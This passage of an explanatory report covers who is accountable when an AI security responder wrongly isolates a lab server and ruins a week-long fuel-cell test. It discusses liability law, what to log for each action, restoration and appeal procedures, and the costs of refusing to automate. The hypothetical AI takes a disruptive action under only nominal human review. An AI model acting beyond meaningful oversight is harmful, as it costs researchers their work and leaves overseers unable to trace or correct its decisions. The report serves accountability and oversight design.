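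People further from the contract have even less chance. A federal court dismissed a proposed class action by passengers, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. Curley (2026) reports in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* that one passenger has since asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The dispute concerns an airline law, so it offers little guidance to laboratories.

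Insurance may not cover the loss from a wrongful shutdown. United Airlines and its cyber insurer sued each other in July 2026 over losses from the CrowdStrike outage, according to *United Airlines, Cyber Insurer Spar Over CrowdStrike Losses* (Patti, 2026). A wrongful containment is an outage without an attacker, so a site should ask its insurer whether its policy covers such outages before turning on automatic containment.

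### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness and counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 set that wording, but some law-firm notes still give the date as after 9 December. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products, so the two sets of rules will overlap for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

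If the fuel-cell laboratory were in Germany and bought its AI responder in 2027, the directive would almost certainly not cover its loss. Only human beings can claim, so the laboratory can't. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally, which rules out the fuel cell and its measurements. A doctoral student might argue that thesis data aren't professional, since the directive doesn't define the term, but that argument is risky.

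Other errors by the same software could be covered. If the software disconnects a gas detector from the network, silencing an alarm, and a technician is injured as a result, the technician can claim compensation. A researcher can also claim for family photos that the software deletes from a laptop, but not for measurements stored on the same laptop. The vendor can't use its contract to avoid such claims. If a court orders the vendor to disclose evidence and it fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the vendor proves otherwise.

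A laboratory that builds its own responder also meets the directive's definition of a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the software on the market or used it in a commercial activity. That defence may work for publicly funded research, but it looks weak if the laboratory sells beam time to companies.

The directive leaves claims under national contract and negligence law intact, so the German laboratory could still sue its vendor under those laws, subject to the contract. The EU has no separate law on liability for AI. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 over whether to revive it.

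Italy has gone further on its own. Under a decree in force since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system can obtain evidence, rely on a presumption that the system caused the harm, and claim directly from the liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027, with a final report expected late that year.

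### Blame without power

After the fuel-cell test fails, the simplest explanation is that the analyst saw the page and did nothing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The analyst absorbs the blame and protects the vendor and the managers who designed the arrangement, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

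The argument against blaming the analyst is strongest where review is a formality because the analyst has only a few minutes for each proposal. Managers know this when they set up the approval button. If the analyst approves a wrongful isolation, the managers can point to the approval as proof that a person was in control. Blaming the analyst also hides the lack of time that caused the mistake, so the next analyst will make the same one.

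Werner, in *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, argues that "the AI acted on its own" is no defence for an organisation that deploys an autonomous system, just as nobody would accept it from a bank whose fraud software froze every customer's account. Werner works for a security company and was writing about the intrusion into Hugging Face, but the argument applies equally to defensive software. A researcher who has lost a week's work needs to speak to someone who can explain the shutdown and change the threshold, which will probably stay where it is if nobody has that job.

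Both arguments can be right, because the person accountable for a shutdown doesn't have to be the person who approved it. The site should name someone with power over the shutdown threshold, the list of protected machines and the night staffing, usually the security chief. The analyst should be accountable only for ignoring evidence on the screen when they had enough time to read it and permission to refuse. If the chief asked for night staff and the university's leaders declined to pay, the chief should record that, since the leaders are then responsible for the gap.

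### What to record for each action

None of this can work if nobody can reconstruct what happened. The table lists what the AI responder should record each time it acts.

| Item | What to keep | Entry for the fuel-cell server |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Original log entries and the score, as well as any summary | File changes from 11:36 p.m.; score 0.93 |
| Model and version | Exact version, its instructions, and the date of the last local test | Version installed on Tuesday; no local test |
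| Threshold | The value, with the precision and costs that justified it | 0.9, assuming 80% precision |
| Authority | The rule that allowed the action, who approved the rule, and who could stop the action | Night isolation of servers, approved by the security chief; analyst had a veto |
| Time | Alert, action, page and first human response | 11:39, 11:40, 11:41 and 11:43 p.m. |
| Reversal | Who restored the machine, when, whether it worked, and what was lost | Day-shift analyst, 8:05 a.m.; seven-day test lost |

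A reviewer could find the main mistake within minutes from the second and third rows, which show that the threshold relied on a test of a different model. Before it acts, the software should save the first four items where it can't edit them later. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted. Saving the original inputs is especially important with a hosted model, because the provider may retire the version before anyone can rerun it.

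The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for establishing who is liable for a wrongful shutdown. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to start a claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Keeping records of containment actions for at least four years would be a sensible default. Even a site that isolates ten machines a day would create only 3,650 records a year.

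### Getting the server back

Published university procedures, such as Wake Forest's and Warwick's, deal mostly with accounts. Warwick's two-hour wait before phoning is tolerable for email, but the fuel cell would have shut down half an hour before its owner was supposed to call. Equipment needs a faster procedure, and its owner needs a way to challenge a refusal.

The fuel-cell laboratory could have done the following:

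1. **Notice, within five minutes.** The software phones the owner and a named deputy as well as the analyst. The message identifies the machine and the suspected attack, and gives a number that someone answers at night. Email alone is a bad choice, because the owner may be asleep or the isolation may have cut off the mail server.
2. **Restoration, within 30 minutes of the owner's reply.** The analyst checks the owner's identity through the staff directory. If the owner recognises the backup program, the analyst first reconnects only the link between the server and the fuel cell. This keeps the test alive, and if the attack turns out to be real, the ransomware still can't reach other servers.
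3. **Appeal, within another 30 minutes if work is at risk.** If the analyst refuses, the owner can call a facility manager and a senior security officer who had no part in setting the threshold. Appeals without a deadline can wait until the next working day.
4. **Review, within a week.** People outside the security chief's team decide whether the isolation was wrongful, what caused it and who pays. They send the result to the owner and add it to the responder's error count.

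If the owner replied by midnight, the first two steps would restore the link by 12:30 a.m., 40 minutes before the shutdown. Even a successful appeal would finish by 1:00 a.m., but that would leave only 10 minutes, so the laboratory should rehearse the calls. A site that doesn't have staff to handle the calls shouldn't let software isolate servers of this kind at night.

The reviewers should also examine a sample of isolations that nobody appealed. A visiting student may not know they can appeal, so counting only complaints would make the software look better than it is. If two wrongful isolations have the same cause, the site should suspend that type of action until it has fixed the cause.

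### When the site refused to automate

If the security chief had instead forbidden automatic isolation of servers, and real ransomware had encrypted the laboratory's files that Friday night before the morning shift saw the alert, the chief would have to answer for that loss too. When an organisation investigates only wrongful shutdowns, its staff learn that they won't be blamed for doing nothing.

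Refusing can still be the right decision. With the new model's 50% precision, isolating a server automatically has an expected cost of $25,000 per alert (0.5 × $50,000), and waiting costs $10,000 (0.5 × $20,000). Waiting is cheaper even though half the alerts concern real attacks. Some of those attacks will do serious damage, but that doesn't make the refusal a mistake. But with the old model's 80% precision, acting costs $10,000 and waiting costs $16,000, so the chief would need another reason to refuse, such as a danger to people.

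A refusal to automate laptop isolation would be much harder to defend. At 14% precision and $200 per error, isolating automatically costs $172 per alert on average, compared with $2,800 for waiting. A chief who refused anyway because a professor once complained would bear much of the responsibility for the next attack that spread from a laptop overnight.

Wrongful shutdowns tend to get more attention than missed attacks. The owner of the fuel cell knows what was lost and whom to call, while people whose data was stolen may never learn that software could have stopped the theft. Target's decision to turn off automatic malware deletion drew attention only after criminals had stolen the card data.

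The site should therefore record a refusal as it would an action, including the estimated precision, the two costs, who refused and when to reconsider. A year is a reasonable limit, or less if the site hires night staff or changes its detector. The vendor may share responsibility for a missed attack if the site had switched automatic action on and the software failed to act. Under the EU directive, a court assessing a product meant to prevent damage must consider any failure to do so, but the limits on who can claim and for what still apply. If the site had switched the function off, it would be difficult to blame the vendor for the software's failure to isolate anything.
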